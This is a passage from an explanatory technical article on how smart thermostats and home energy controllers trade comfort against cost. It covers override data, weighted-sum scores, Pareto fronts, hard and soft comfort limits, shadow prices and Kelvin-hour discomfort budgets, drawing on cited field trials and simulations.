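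Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Xcel confirmed the lockout affected 22,000 customers for several hours. Boston 25 News gives 22,000 as the programme's entire membership, so the figure doesn't measure how many people tried to change the temperature. One customer told Denver7, a television station, that his thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C) when it was 90 °F (32 °C) outside. Others complained on social media, some reporting indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C).

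The lock removed the residents' control and also the evidence that their overrides would have provided. When nobody can override, satisfied and dissatisfied residents both have an override rate of 0 per cent, so in the earlier example the estimate of dissatisfaction would stay at 50 per cent after a silent evening. The thermostat log would show no successful overrides during the lockout, just as it would if every home were perfectly comfortable. A controller trained on this log, without data about the lock, could overestimate how well customers tolerate 26 °C.

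The complaints on social media were a poor replacement because they came only from people who used social media and were angry enough to post, and Xcel could not easily match them to particular homes. The company may have had a good reason for the lock, since a power failure on a hot day would also harm residents, and it emphasised that the programme was voluntary. But a locked thermostat could still record each attempt to change the temperature, which would preserve some evidence while the grid was short of power.

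### Who overrides least

Overrides do not capture the discomfort of people who cannot work the device. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) notes that residents may not know what their energy systems can do, and that poor interfaces limit their ability to use them. Such a resident might be uncomfortable every evening and never override the controller. Research on smart thermostats probably understates this problem, because much of it relies on people who chose to install one or agreed to share their data.

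Residents who do not pay the bill, such as lodgers, teenagers or elderly parents living with relatives, may also feel they are not entitled to turn up the heating. A tenant may have no access to the app because the landlord controls it. Residents who have access but do not pay could instead turn the heating up more, because the extra warmth costs them nothing. Little direct evidence seems to exist on which effect is larger, so there is no basis for building either assumption into a controller that lacks data on who pays.

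Some residents give up on overriding the thermostat. On many smart thermostats an override lasts only two to four hours before the schedule returns, so a resident who is cold every night has to repeat it every night. If the heat pump is also too weak to reach the chosen temperature, overriding may achieve little, and the resident may eventually buy a space heater or go to bed early instead. A controller trained to reduce overrides could even learn to make residents give up on them.

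Misreading these residents matters because designers want to use past behaviour to decide how much discomfort each home should bear. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* uses more than 151,000 interactions with ecobee thermostats to predict the effects of replacing a uniform temperature change with one suited to each household. *How can we make demand response programs more attractive to residential customers*, from IBPSA-USA, an association of building simulation specialists, recommends larger changes for homes that tolerate them, while keeping the residents' ability to override. This is sensible if the tolerance is real, but a resident who never overrides because they cannot use the thermostat would be given larger temperature changes with no way to object.

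The label "tolerant" can be misleading. Kaspar and colleagues applied it to residents who typically waited until the room was at 19.2 °C before raising the setting, compared with 21.0 °C for the "average" group. Tolerant residents may like cooler rooms, or they may dislike them and be saving money. In the simulation, the five homes with tolerant residents produced 444 of the 692 overrides. The buildings also differed, so the residents' type may not be the cause, but a home with this label will not necessarily have few overrides.

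### The case for relying on overrides

Overrides still have advantages over surveys. They are easy to collect and can arrive at any hour, while the resident is experiencing the conditions in question. At the Californian rate of 1.7 a day, a home would produce about 50 overrides in 30 days, compared with three discomfort forms in that home trial. An override also takes some effort, and usually some money if it calls for more heating or cooling, so it is better evidence of what the resident wants than a ticked box on a survey.

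That argument is sound for overrides, but the effort of overriding also makes silence less informative. Suppose overriding becomes harder, so that only 10 per cent of dissatisfied residents and 1 per cent of satisfied ones do it on a given evening. If half of all residents are dissatisfied, the dissatisfied share rises from 86 to 91 per cent among those who override, and from 42 to 48 per cent among those who don't. The controller then learns almost nothing from silence, because 48 per cent is close to the share among all residents.

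Besides providing data, easy overrides can help keep households in a programme. The Alaskan residents considered the ability to override an important condition for letting anyone else control their heating, and in interviews afterwards they said it built trust and encouraged them to keep taking part. A programme that makes overriding difficult may record fewer overrides for a winter and then lose the household.

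## Adding comfort and cost into one score

Overrides and surveys give a designer some evidence of discomfort, but a controller also needs to know how much money to spend on preventing it. Designers usually settle this with a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results into one score. With two objectives, one weight is enough:

score = cost + w × discomfort

The controller chooses the plan with the lowest score, which is cost plus w times discomfort. If cost is in euros and discomfort in Kelvin-hours, w is in euros per Kelvin-hour and represents the most the household would pay to avoid one Kelvin-hour of discomfort. At w = 0.40, the controller will spend 30 cents to prevent a Kelvin-hour, but not 50 cents.

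### Three plans for one evening

Suppose the controller has three plans for a winter evening. Plan A costs €3.00 and keeps the room inside the comfort band throughout. Plan B costs €2.20 and leaves 3 Kelvin-hours of cold, and plan C costs €1.00 and leaves 4. Their scores depend on the weight:

| w (€ per Kh) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 1.80 | C |
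| 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.70 | 3.00 | A and C tie |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.20 | 5.00 | A |
| 1.50 | 3.00 | 6.70 | 7.00 | A |

A wins when the weight w is above €0.50, and C wins when it is below. B never wins, because it beats A only if w is below about €0.27 and beats C only if w is above €1.20.

Yet B is a reasonable plan. A is warmer but more expensive, and C is cheaper but colder, so neither is better than B on both counts. All three plans are on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where improving one objective means worsening another. A plan that cost €3.20 and left 1 Kelvin-hour would not be on the front, because A is both cheaper and warmer.

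A graph with discomfort on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis shows why no weight w gives B the lowest score. Plans with equal scores lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, more steeply for a larger w. Moving this line towards the origin lowers the score, so the last plan it touches has the lowest score. At 3 Kelvin-hours, the line from A to C is at €1.50, and B is 70 cents above it. The moving line therefore passes B before it reaches at least one of A and C, whatever its slope.

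The same happens to any plan in a non-convex part of a Pareto front, where the front bulges away from the origin. Das and Dennis described this limitation in 1997, and Lin and colleagues list it among the weighted sum's drawbacks for home energy management. A limit on discomfort can still select such a plan. The rule "at most 3 Kelvin-hours, as cheaply as possible" excludes C and selects B, which is cheaper than A.

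The weighted sum cannot select B at any value of w. Whether this matters depends on how the household experiences discomfort. Moving from A to B saves 80 cents for 3 Kelvin-hours, or about 27 cents each, while moving from B to C saves €1.20 for one more. A household that dislikes every Kelvin-hour equally has no reason to stop at B, because if the first saving is worth the cold, the second is a better bargain. But some people might hardly notice 3 Kelvin-hours and find the fourth miserable, so B could be the best plan for them.

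A designer can get B chosen by making the discomfort term steeper. In this example, squaring the Kelvin-hours is not enough, but raising them to the fourth power works if the weight is between about 0.007 and 0.010. However, few residents could say whether 0.008 euros per Kelvin-hour to the fourth power is a fair price, and the range would be different for another evening's plans.

Fronts with this shape arise mainly when a controller cannot blend its options. A heat pump with adjustable power can usually run halfway between two heating plans, and in a simple model of the house the result is no worse than the average of the two. A washing machine cannot run half a cycle, and Lin and colleagues model such appliances as drawing constant power for a fixed run, which the controller can move but not divide. A household could alternate between A and C on different evenings, but that does not help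 someone who wants B tonight.

### How units change the weight

Changing the units of either term changes what w means, even if its number stays the same. At w = 1 with costs in euros, plan A wins. If a programmer switches the costs to cents and leaves w at 1, the scores become 300 for A, 223 for B and 104 for C. C now wins because the household's comfort is worth one cent per Kelvin-hour instead of one euro.

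The discomfort term can cause the same error. Suppose w is €0.20 per Kelvin-hour and the program checks the temperature every 15 minutes. If it adds up the degrees outside the band at each check without multiplying by 0.25 hours, it counts one Kelvin-hour as four. The effective weight rises to €0.80, and the controller switches from C to A.

Designers of learned controllers often add scaling factors, which make the weight harder to interpret. Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, use a common form of reward:

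reward = −(1 − ω) × λ_P × P − ω × λ_C × C

P is the power demand, C is the distance from the comfort limits in degrees, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The constants λ_P and λ_C bring power and temperature to a similar scale. The exchange rate between the two objectives depends on these constants as well as on ω, so setting ω to 0.5 does not by itself make them equally important. If ω is 0.5, λ_P is 0.0001 per watt and λ_C is 1 per degree, an hour at one degree outside the limits counts as much as 10 kilowatt-hours, which cost €3 at €0.30 each. If λ_P is 0.001 instead, the same hour counts as much as €0.30 of electricity.

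Some scaling factors vary from building to building. *Building2Building* (2026), a set of simulated buildings for testing learned controllers, divides the energy term by a constant that depends on the type of building and on how well a baseline controller performs there. This keeps the energy term at a manageable size during training. But if the constant is twice as large for a leaky house as for an insulated one, a kilowatt-hour counts half as much in the leaky house. With the same weights, the controller there will use up to twice as much energy for the same gain in comfort. The formula also uses energy per square metre, so how much a kilowatt-hour counts depends on floor area too. A resident who copied a neighbour's setting could get a very different balance of warmth and cost.

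Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write that weighted scores transfer poorly between buildings in both MPC and RL. An RL program optimizes whatever trade-off between comfort and cost the weights set, even one the designer did not intend. Their paper cites an earlier study by Biemann and colleagues, who repeated their tests with different reward formulas and in different weather to check that their findings did not depend on one choice of weights.

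### How designers choose weights

Researchers choose most weights by trial and error. Togashi's 2025 review of 79 studies found 68 different reward structures, with weights set this way, according to *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026). If each study used one structure, at least 57 structures appeared in only one study, so comparing scores directly across studies would make little sense.

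Trial and error is a reasonable way to find out what a weight does, as Liebeskind and colleagues' sweep of twelve weights illustrates. A designer runs a simulation, checks the temperatures and the bill, and adjusts w until both are acceptable. The problem is that the designer decides what is acceptable. A designer who stops when the room is at 20 °C and the bill is €90 has decided how much money the residents' comfort is worth, perhaps without calculating it.

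The choice of weights can also decide which controller scores higher. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) trained controllers with a weight of 0.1 on energy and the rest on comfort, then recalculated their scores at other weights. As the weight on energy rose, the default strategy's score rose quickly and eventually passed those of the learned controllers. This comparison puts the learned controllers at a disadvantage, because retraining them at each weight was impractical. Still, somebody who cares more about energy than the original designer did could reasonably prefer the default strategy to the controllers as trained.

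Lin and colleagues object that the objectives in a weighted sum often have different units, that the total may not be meaningful, and that the result is highly sensitive to weights nobody has derived systematically. The first two objections are strongest when w has no units. Stating w in euros per Kelvin-hour makes the total an amount of money, but it does not show that the amount is right. Lin and colleagues prefer methods that calculate the Pareto front before anyone chooses a plan. A resident can then compare actual plans, but choosing one every evening would soon become a chore.

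Another complaint is that most designers fix the weights once, while residents' wishes change. *Integration of Multi-Mode Preference into Home Energy Management System* (Sumayli and Anubi, 2025) replaces the fixed weights with three modes that residents can select for the whole home or for each appliance. The default mode makes no changes. The middle mode lets the temperature move 1 °C either side of its setting and gives appliances such as washing machines 12 hours to finish and a car 6 hours to charge. The most flexible mode doubles these limits. Residents can probably judge these options more easily than a price per kelvin-hour.

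Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, still use weights but vary them with the outdoor temperature. Varying the weights can make sense, because a Kelvin-hour may matter less to someone under a duvet at 3 a.m. than to someone eating dinner. But the designer must then justify the weight at every outdoor temperature.

### A field comparison in one house

The trial mentioned earlier, in which residents filed three discomfort forms, shows how much these choices can affect a reported saving. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested an MPC controller and an RL controller in the same occupied house, a 208-square-metre 1920s building in Indiana with a heat pump. Both controllers changed the thermostat setting once an hour and were meant to follow a schedule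 of 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C at other times. After excluding days with missing data or too few hours of operation, they had 23 days for each controller and 65 days of normal thermostat operation.

Both controllers' objectives included the price of energy, a charge for peak power and a weight on each degree-hour away from the target temperature. For MPC, the program tried several weights every 12 hours and picked the lowest one that kept the predicted percentage of dissatisfied people (PPD) below 10 per cent. It then multiplied this weight by hand-tuned factors of 1.1 during the day and 0.2 at night. A high weight at night would have made the controller less likely to warm the house before the morning. For RL, the researchers used a fixed weight of $3 per degree-hour, chosen after trying values in simulation.

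One estimate of savings compared each day's electricity use with the outdoor temperature, so it included any energy the controller saved by letting the house cool down. A second estimate used the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures instead, which excluded those savings and left the savings from running the equipment more efficiently.

| | Normal operation | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
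| Saving, adjusted for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Saving, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Average PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

RL has the higher estimated saving on the first measure and MPC on the second. Neither difference between the controllers is statistically significant, so the trial did not establish that either one saves more. The 95 per cent confidence interval for RL's weather-adjusted saving runs from 2.6 to 38.3 per cent. Adjusting for indoor temperature removed more than half of RL's estimated saving and more than a third of MPC's. A savings figure means little without a comfort figure, because switching the heating off would save 100 per cent.

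Even the adjusted figure doesn't measure how the residents felt. The researchers calculated PPD with fixed assumptions about clothing and activity, so it varied only with indoor temperature. Some of the lost warmth may also not have been a sacrifice, since the schedule averages 19.5 °C over a day and the house was 0.4 °C warmer than that under normal operation.

With a weight on comfort, the two controllers can be compared even though they kept the house at different temperatures. At an outdoor temperature of 0 °C, the researchers' first set of estimates puts electricity use at about 42.0 kilowatt-hours a day for MPC and 40.5 for RL. At the local price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, RL saves about 22 cents a day. It also kept the house 0.8 °C cooler on average, which adds up to about 19 degree-hours a day. A household would therefore prefer RL only if it valued a degree-hour of warmth at less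 than about 1.1 cents. This is a rough calculation, because the difference in energy use may be due to chance, but a resident could judge whether a degree-hour of warmth is worth that much to them.

The RL results also show that the comfort weight stated in a formula may not be the one that governs the heating. According to the researchers' second set of estimates, keeping the house one degree warmer under normal operation took about 5.1 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost about 3 cents an hour. The stated weight was $3 per degree-hour, nearly 100 times that cost. A controller that acted directly on that weight should have given up very little warmth, but on a representative cold day RL kept the house one to two degrees below the schedule.

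Part of the explanation is that the controller chose settings using a second, internal score, and the $3 weight only guided gradual changes to that score. The internal score's weight on temperature started near zero, rose quickly on the first day and was still changing when the trial ended a month later. The thermostat also had its own sensor in a different place, and often stopped the heating before the house reached the controller's planned temperature. A designer who reports a weight should therefore also report the temperatures it produced.

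Tuning weights separately for each home is expensive. Mulayim and colleagues spent about 10 working days tuning the MPC system in this first trial. They expect later installations to take less time, but estimate that even one day of an engineer's time could cost more than $1,000, which is several years of energy savings for a typical home. A commercial product will probably need a default weight, or a quick way for residents to set their own.

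### What a stated preference reveals

An app could ask residents to set a slider between "comfort" and "savings". Suppose someone chooses 70 per cent comfort and 30 per cent savings, a ratio of 2.33. If the program measures discomfort in Kelvin-hours and cost in euros, w is €2.33 and the program chooses plan A. If it measures cost in cents, w is 2.33 cents and it chooses plan C. The resident has expressed the same preference in both cases and cannot know which plan will result.

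Asking people which objective matters more has a similar problem, because the answer depends on the amounts. Most people would pay one cent to avoid 10 Kelvin-hours, and few would pay €500 to avoid one Kelvin-hour. Someone who says comfort matters more to them than money has not said where between these extremes they would stop paying.

A choice between specific plans is more informative. Someone who chooses A over C is willing to pay €2 to avoid 4 Kelvin-hours, so their w is at least €0.50. If A's price then rises to €4.60 and they switch to C, their w is at most €0.90. These two answers narrow the range enough for many evenings. Someone who chooses B from the original three plans would accept 3 Kelvin-hours to save 80 cents but would pay €1.20 to avoid a fourth, so no constant w describes what they want.

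A resident who gives these answers on a phone has to imagine what 4 Kelvin-hours feel like, and may choose differently while sitting in the cold. In a shared home, the person answering may not be the one who feels the cold or pays the bill. A low w can also mean that money is short, so a designer should not take it as evidence that the residents are content.

A preferred temperature gives even less information about w. In the Indiana house, the residents supplied the schedule of 18 and 20 °C, and the engineers set the price of departing from it. Two households could both ask for 20 °C even if one would pay ten times as much as the other to avoid 19 °C. Sumayli and Anubi's modes give more information because they record how large a departure a resident will accept, but they don't record how much money would make a departure worthwhile.

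### The case for stating a weight

Every choice between comfort and money implies a range for w, so even a designer who dislikes weights cannot avoid them altogether. Under the rule "at most 3 Kelvin-hours", the controller chooses B over C, spending €1.20 to avoid one Kelvin-hour. It also chooses B over A, although spending another 80 cents would avoid three. A thermostat setting implies a price too. If a resident of the Indiana house knows what heating costs and raises the setting from 20 to 21 °C, the extra degree must be worth at least about 3 cents an hour to them.

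Stating the weight in euros per Kelvin-hour lets people dispute it. If a company publishes a default of €1 per Kelvin-hour, a resident can object that they would accept a colder room for half that amount, and a consumer group can compare the default with another company's. Both are hard to do if the company publishes only an ω of 0.5 and two unexplained scaling constants.

A weight also lets the controller respond to prices. If electricity became ten times as expensive, the three plans would cost €30, €22 and €10. With the limit of 3 Kelvin-hours, the controller would still choose B, which costs €12 more than C and avoids only one Kelvin-hour. With the weighted sum at w = 1, it would switch from A to C, as many households probably would.

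The controller seldom needs a figure as precise as €0.83 per Kelvin-hour, which is more precise than anybody's preferences. To choose among the three original plans, a designer only has to know whether the household's w is above or below €0.50. A household that is unsure whether it would pay €0.80 or €2 to avoid a Kelvin-hour gets plan A either way.

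## Treating comfort as a limit or a budget

A designer who would rather not put a price on comfort can set a limit on discomfort instead, and have the controller find the cheapest plan that keeps the room inside the comfort band. Engineers write this problem in two forms:

hard: minimise cost, subject to L ≤ T ≤ U at every step

soft: minimise cost + w × s, subject to L − s ≤ T ≤ U + s and s ≥ 0

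T is the predicted indoor temperature, and L and U are the lower and upper ends of the band. In the soft form, the slack s is how far the plan goes outside the band, and w is the penalty weight on s. The hard form has no weight. The soft form is mathematically a weighted sum, but designers usually try to set w high enough that the controller leaves the band only when it has to.

### When the limit cannot be met

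Suppose a resident leaves a window open and the room is at 19 °C at 18:00, when the lower limit rises to 21 °C. No heat pump setting can warm the room by two degrees in 15 minutes, so the hard problem has no solution. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) points out that the program then has no setting to send and the designer must provide a second controller to take over. In a house, this could be the old thermostat. The soft problem always has a solution, which here is probably to run the heat pump at full power and accept some slack.

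A hard limit therefore needs a rule for when it cannot be met. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) first minimise the violation, then choose the cheapest of the plans that violate the limit least. This is equivalent to the soft form with an infinitely large weight on the violation.

Liebeskind and colleagues simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and floor heating but no cooling. A test could begin with the room outside the comfort band, so a strictly hard limit was impossible to meet. Their "hard" version was instead a soft limit with a weight of 1,000, which they compared with a weight of 2, the largest in their sweep. Over three 14-day test periods, the hard version of MPC used 6.8 per cent more energy and had 33 per cent less violation. It still averaged 4.3 kelvin-hours of violation per period,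 even with exact forecasts, which a real controller would not have.

### What a stricter limit costs

The shadow price of a limit is what it costs, at the margin, to meet the limit one unit more strictly. Take an evening on which the heat pump can adjust its power smoothly, and suppose that allowing v Kelvin-hours of cold gives a heating cost, in euros, of

f(v) = 1 + (v − 4)²/8, for v from 0 to 4

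Allowing no cold costs €3, and allowing 4 Kelvin-hours costs €1. The slope of f is (v − 4)/4, so at v = 0 the household saves money at a rate of €1 per Kelvin-hour allowed, which is the shadow price of a limit of zero. The rate falls as the limit loosens, so the first whole Kelvin-hour saves about 88 cents. At a limit of 2 Kelvin-hours the shadow price is 50 cents, and at 4 it is zero because more cold would save nothing.

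A soft limit with a linear penalty adds w × v to the cost. When w is below €1, the total is lowest where the slope of f equals −w, which gives v = 4 − 4w. When w is €1 or more, the best choice is v = 0. With a squared penalty, w × v², the best choice is v = 1/(0.25 + 2w), which never reaches zero.

| w | Cold allowed with a linear penalty (Kh) | Cold allowed with a squared penalty (Kh) |
|---|---|---|
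| 0.25 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 |

Allowing a hundredth of a Kelvin-hour of cold saves about one cent. At w = 10, the linear penalty for it is 10 cents, but the squared penalty is only a tenth of a cent. Under the squared penalty, some cold is therefore always worth allowing.

Once the linear weight exceeds the shadow price, the soft problem has the same solution as the hard one wherever the hard one can be solved. Engineers call this the exact-penalty result, and for its use in MPC they often cite *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000). *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (Jerez, Goulart and colleagues, 2013) states the theorem for convex problems, which include this example. With several limits, the weight must exceed the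 largest of their shadow prices. The result still holds if a squared term is added, as long as the linear term is large enough.

A controller can also penalize only the discomfort beyond an allowance. In the earlier example with plans A, B and C, plan B cost €2.20 and left 3 Kelvin-hours of cold, and no weight on total discomfort could make it the best choice. If the household allows 3 Kelvin-hours, A scores 3.00, B scores 2.20 and C scores 1.00 + w. B then has the lowest score whenever the weight w is above €1.20.

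But designers rarely know the shadow price beforehand. Jerez and colleagues note that it must cover every state the system could start from, so engineers tune the weight instead. Setting an enormous weight can also cause problems. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) warns that beyond some size the penalty is so much larger than the original objective that the solver can no longer detect changes in that objective. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* also gives an example in which a large linear term does harm.

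The Brussels house gives some idea of how high shadow prices can be. For its 192 square metres of floor area, at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, Liebeskind and colleagues' figures imply that avoiding a Kelvin-hour cost between 2 and 17 cents over the middle of their range of weights. Moving from the largest weight to the hard version cost about €4 per Kelvin-hour avoided. A household that would pay at most €1 to avoid a Kelvin-hour should therefore accept some cold in that house rather than pay for the hard version.

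### A test in simulated commercial buildings

Chen and colleagues compared hard and soft limits in the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which one program must run the heating, ventilation and cooling of simulated commercial buildings it has not encountered before. The score, where lower is better, weights comfort loss at 0.6 and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.2 each. Comfort loss estimates the productivity people lose when a room is outside its band.

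Both versions of their MPC controller used the same building model and solver and differed only in how they treated the comfort band. The researchers ran them for 30 simulated days in each of 30 training scenarios (six buildings in five climates). They then generated 48 new buildings to test whether a weight that worked in training would work elsewhere.

| Weight in the soft version (watts per degree) | Score against the hard version, training | Score against the hard version, 48 new buildings |
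|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Same | Same |
| 10,000 | 0.2% better | 3.9% worse |
| 3,000 | 7.5% worse | 379% worse |
| 1,000 | 1,573% worse | About 5,600% worse |

The shadow price explains the pattern in the training buildings. When Chen and colleagues lowered the weight from 10,000 to 3,000, comfort loss rose by 1.47 thousandths per step, while the weighted cost of energy and carbon fell by 0.22 thousandths. Each unit of comfort given up reduced cost by about 0.15 units. A unit of comfort counts for 0.6 in the competition's score, about four times as much, so giving up comfort made the score worse. The 0.15 is an average over a wide range of weights and depends on the competition's units.

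The best weight in training, 10,000, scored more than 1 per cent worse than the hard limit in only six of the 48 new buildings. The largest loss was 11.6 per cent, in Phoenix's climate. But comfort loss in the new buildings nearly doubled, while energy and carbon costs fell by less than 1 per cent. Shadow prices were higher in some of these buildings, so the penalty that had kept rooms inside the band in training was too small there.

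A weight can fail in the same way within a single house. In the earlier example, a linear penalty of €2 per Kelvin-hour kept the room fully inside the band. If electricity becomes ten times as expensive, the shadow price rises from €1 to €10 and the same penalty allows 3.2 Kelvin-hours outside the band. This is the correct response if €2 was what the residents would pay to avoid each Kelvin-hour. But if €2 was only a number large enough to enforce the band, the controller has stopped enforcing it without anyone deciding that it should.

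Chen and colleagues also show when a soft limit is better. They rescored the completed training runs with smaller comfort weights, which is possible because the simulator records comfort and costs separately. Once the comfort weight fell below the shadow price of 0.15, meeting the limit cost more than the comfort was worth under the new score. The best soft version beat the hard one by 1.8 per cent at a comfort weight of 0.06, by 2.5 per cent at 0.02 and by 28 per cent at 0.006, a weight that values comfort at a twenty-fifth of what it costs to provide.

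This comparison is weaker evidence for homes than it appears. Competition organisers set the 0.6, and residents have no equivalent number. The controllers planned only one five-minute step ahead and left morning warm-up to fixed rules, so the test provides little evidence about warming a house before energy becomes expensive in the evening. The exact-penalty result also assumes a program that solves the problem at every step. A learned controller given the competition's penalty never learned to keep to the band.

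### The edge of the band

A comfort limit specifies which temperatures a resident will accept but not which they prefer, so a controller that minimizes cost does no better than the limit requires. In winter, the cheapest plan within a band of 21 to 25 °C usually keeps the home at 21 °C. Suppose a resident chose that band because they like 23 °C and can tolerate 21 °C. They will get 21 °C most evenings, even if they would happily pay 10 cents an hour for another degree that costs only 3.

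The effect appeared in the occupied Swiss house where Shi and Jones tested their controller. The house's usual heating controller kept the monitored floor at an average of 22.1 °C, on a measure that combines room and floor temperatures. During the three trials of the new controller, the average was between 21.6 and 21.7 °C, close to the normal lower limit of 21.5 °C. The weather differed between the trials, but temperature logs from the strictest one also show the room staying near the lower limit.

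If the controller aims for exactly 21 °C, the lower limit of the comfort band, and its predictions are as likely to be too high as too low, the room will be too cold about half the time. Shi and Jones therefore narrow the band by a safety margin. They measure the model's prediction errors over five earlier days and set the margin to cover 98 per cent of them. A less accurate model needs a wider margin, so the household pays for more heat.

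A designer could let residents raise the lower limit, or add a small reward for temperatures nearer the middle of the band. But the reward would need a weight for comfort against cost, which the limit was supposed to avoid. Neither change helps people who cannot tell 21 from 22 °C, and for them the controller should choose the cheaper temperature.

### Allowing a share of violations

A chance constraint allows the controller to break a limit with a small, stated probability. For example, it might require at least a 95 per cent probability that the predicted temperature stays inside the band. The alternative is to plan for the worst weather and the worst model error together, but then the controller nearly always heats more than it needs to. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2013) uses room temperature as an example of a limit that a controller can occasionally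 break without major harm.

To calculate such a probability, the program needs to know how forecast errors are distributed, which few homes can supply. Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2024), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, replace it with a target for the share of time outside the band and a running allowance:

new allowance = old allowance + η × (α − v)

Here α is the target share, η sets the speed of adjustment, and v is 1 if the room is outside the band at that step and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5 per cent, one step outside the band uses up the allowance gained over 19 steps inside it. As the allowance shrinks, the controller plans for larger errors. When it reaches zero, the building's ordinary controller takes over until the allowance recovers.

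The method met its targets in three simulated cases and an occupied campus building. With a 5 per cent violation target, it used 11.2 to 30.1 per cent less energy than the default controllers, which the researchers describe as conservative. It used only 2.8 to 5.0 per cent more energy than with looser targets, and violations fell by 40 to 80 per cent. Most of the available saving was therefore possible with little time outside the band.

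A resident who agrees to be cold for five per cent of a day (72 minutes) has not agreed to how cold the home may get during that time.

### A Kelvin-hour budget

Shi and Jones set the allowance in Kelvin-hours instead of time. The user chooses the average violation to allow per 15-minute step before the controller starts, and the program keeps a running account:

η(t) = η(t − 1) + K × (α − v(t))

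This time α is the budget in Kelvin-hours per step, v(t) is the violation that occurred in the latest step, and K is a gain, set at 0.25. A budget of 0.02 Kelvin-hours per step comes to 1.92 a day, equivalent to being 0.08 °C outside the band all the time. The controller then moves both ends of the band outwards by

δ = η(t)/Δt − ε

where Δt is the step length of 0.25 hours and ε is the safety margin. A negative δ moves the ends inwards. The shift can never be below −ε, and in the simulations it could not exceed 1 °C. With these settings, each Kelvin-hour of unused budget loosens the band by one degree until it reaches the cap.

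Suppose the lower limit is 21 °C, the budget is 0.02 Kelvin-hours per quarter-hour and the margin is 0.3 °C. The account starts at zero, so the controller first aims to stay above 21.3 °C. After ten hours without a violation, the unused budget is 0.8 Kelvin-hours and the controller's limit has fallen to 20.5 °C. A quarter-hour at 20.5 °C then uses 0.125 Kelvin-hours and adds 0.02, so the controller's limit rises by about 0.1 °C. If conditions stayed constant and the room followed the controller's limit exactly, the temperature would settle at 20.92 °C.

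If the household exceeds its discomfort budget, the limit returns to 21.3 °C and stays there until the balance is positive again. An open window that causes 4 kelvin-hours of cold takes about two days of normal budget to offset. The controller does not overheat the room to compensate, which is sensible because later warmth does not undo earlier cold.

One weakness of the account is that the published formula caps how far the band can loosen but not how much surplus can build up. After a two-week holiday in which the house stayed inside its wide unoccupied band, a budget of 0.02 would leave about 27 kelvin-hours unused. The controller could then keep the room one degree below the normal limit for more than 24 hours after the family returned. Resetting the account when they come home would prevent this.

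The budget also averages over hours when nobody is home. In the simulated Brussels house, the family is home for 11 hours on a weekday, and the lower limit is 16 °C for the other 13. The controller can use the whole day's 1.92 Kelvin-hours while the family is home, so the average deviation they experience could be about 0.17 °C rather than 0.08 °C, which is still small.

### What the budget achieved in simulation

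Shi and Jones simulated the Brussels house for two weeks around its most demanding heating day, repeating each test with 20 sets of measurement and forecast errors. The average violation was close to the budget, at 0.0198 for a budget of 0.02 and 0.0496 for a budget of 0.05. It stayed close with four kinds of building model. When large measurement errors were combined with poor forecasts, the violation averaged 0.043 under the looser budget and varied more between runs.

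At the strictest budget tested, 0.005 Kelvin-hours per step, the controller used 31.9 per cent less energy than the default controller and caused 36.2 per cent less comfort violation. A budget ten times as large raised the energy saving only to 35.7 per cent, so most of the saving must come from something other than allowing more discomfort. A likely source is the heating of the empty house, which the default controller kept at about 20.5 °C and the budget controller could let cool to 16 °C.

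Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.05 added about 40 Kelvin-hours of discomfort over the two weeks and saved about 15 kilowatt-hours. At €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, the household would save roughly 12 cents for each additional Kelvin-hour. Some households would accept that, but a designer could reasonably show them the figure first.

An ordinary soft limit with a squared penalty and a slack weight of 2 also averaged a violation of about 0.02, and it used slightly less energy than the budget controller. But it allowed a lot of cold early on, and the researchers found the right weight by trying several. The advantage of the budget is that the user can choose the average violation beforehand.

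Separate budgets also worked for two rooms that share a heat pump. In a simulated apartment in Milan, the rooms averaged 0.0194 and 0.0491 against budgets of 0.02 and 0.05. Two residents who disagree about warmth could each have a budget for the room they use most. But relaxing one room's budget saved only 1 to 2 per cent of the energy, about the same as the variation between runs, so the less demanding resident would gain little by giving up warmth.

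### Trials in an occupied home

The six-day field trials took place in a single-family Swiss house with a heat pump and underfloor heating. The residents agreed to let the program control one floor, which it treated as always occupied. Their feedback also influenced the choice of temperature measure and the temperature band, whose lower limit fell from 21.5 °C to as low as 19.5 °C in strong sunshine. The budget controller could loosen the band by at most 0.5 °C, and only temperatures below the band counted as violations.

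| Controller, 2026 | Budget (Kh per day) | Result (Kh per day) | Heat used (kWh per day) | Average outdoor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual controller, 20–26 February | – | 0.2 | 97.1 | 8.1 °C |
| Budget of 0.015, 22–28 March | 1.4 | 1.4 | 83.9 | 6.3 °C |
| Budget of 0.030, 11–17 May | 2.9 | 2.7 | 62.6 | 9.7 °C |
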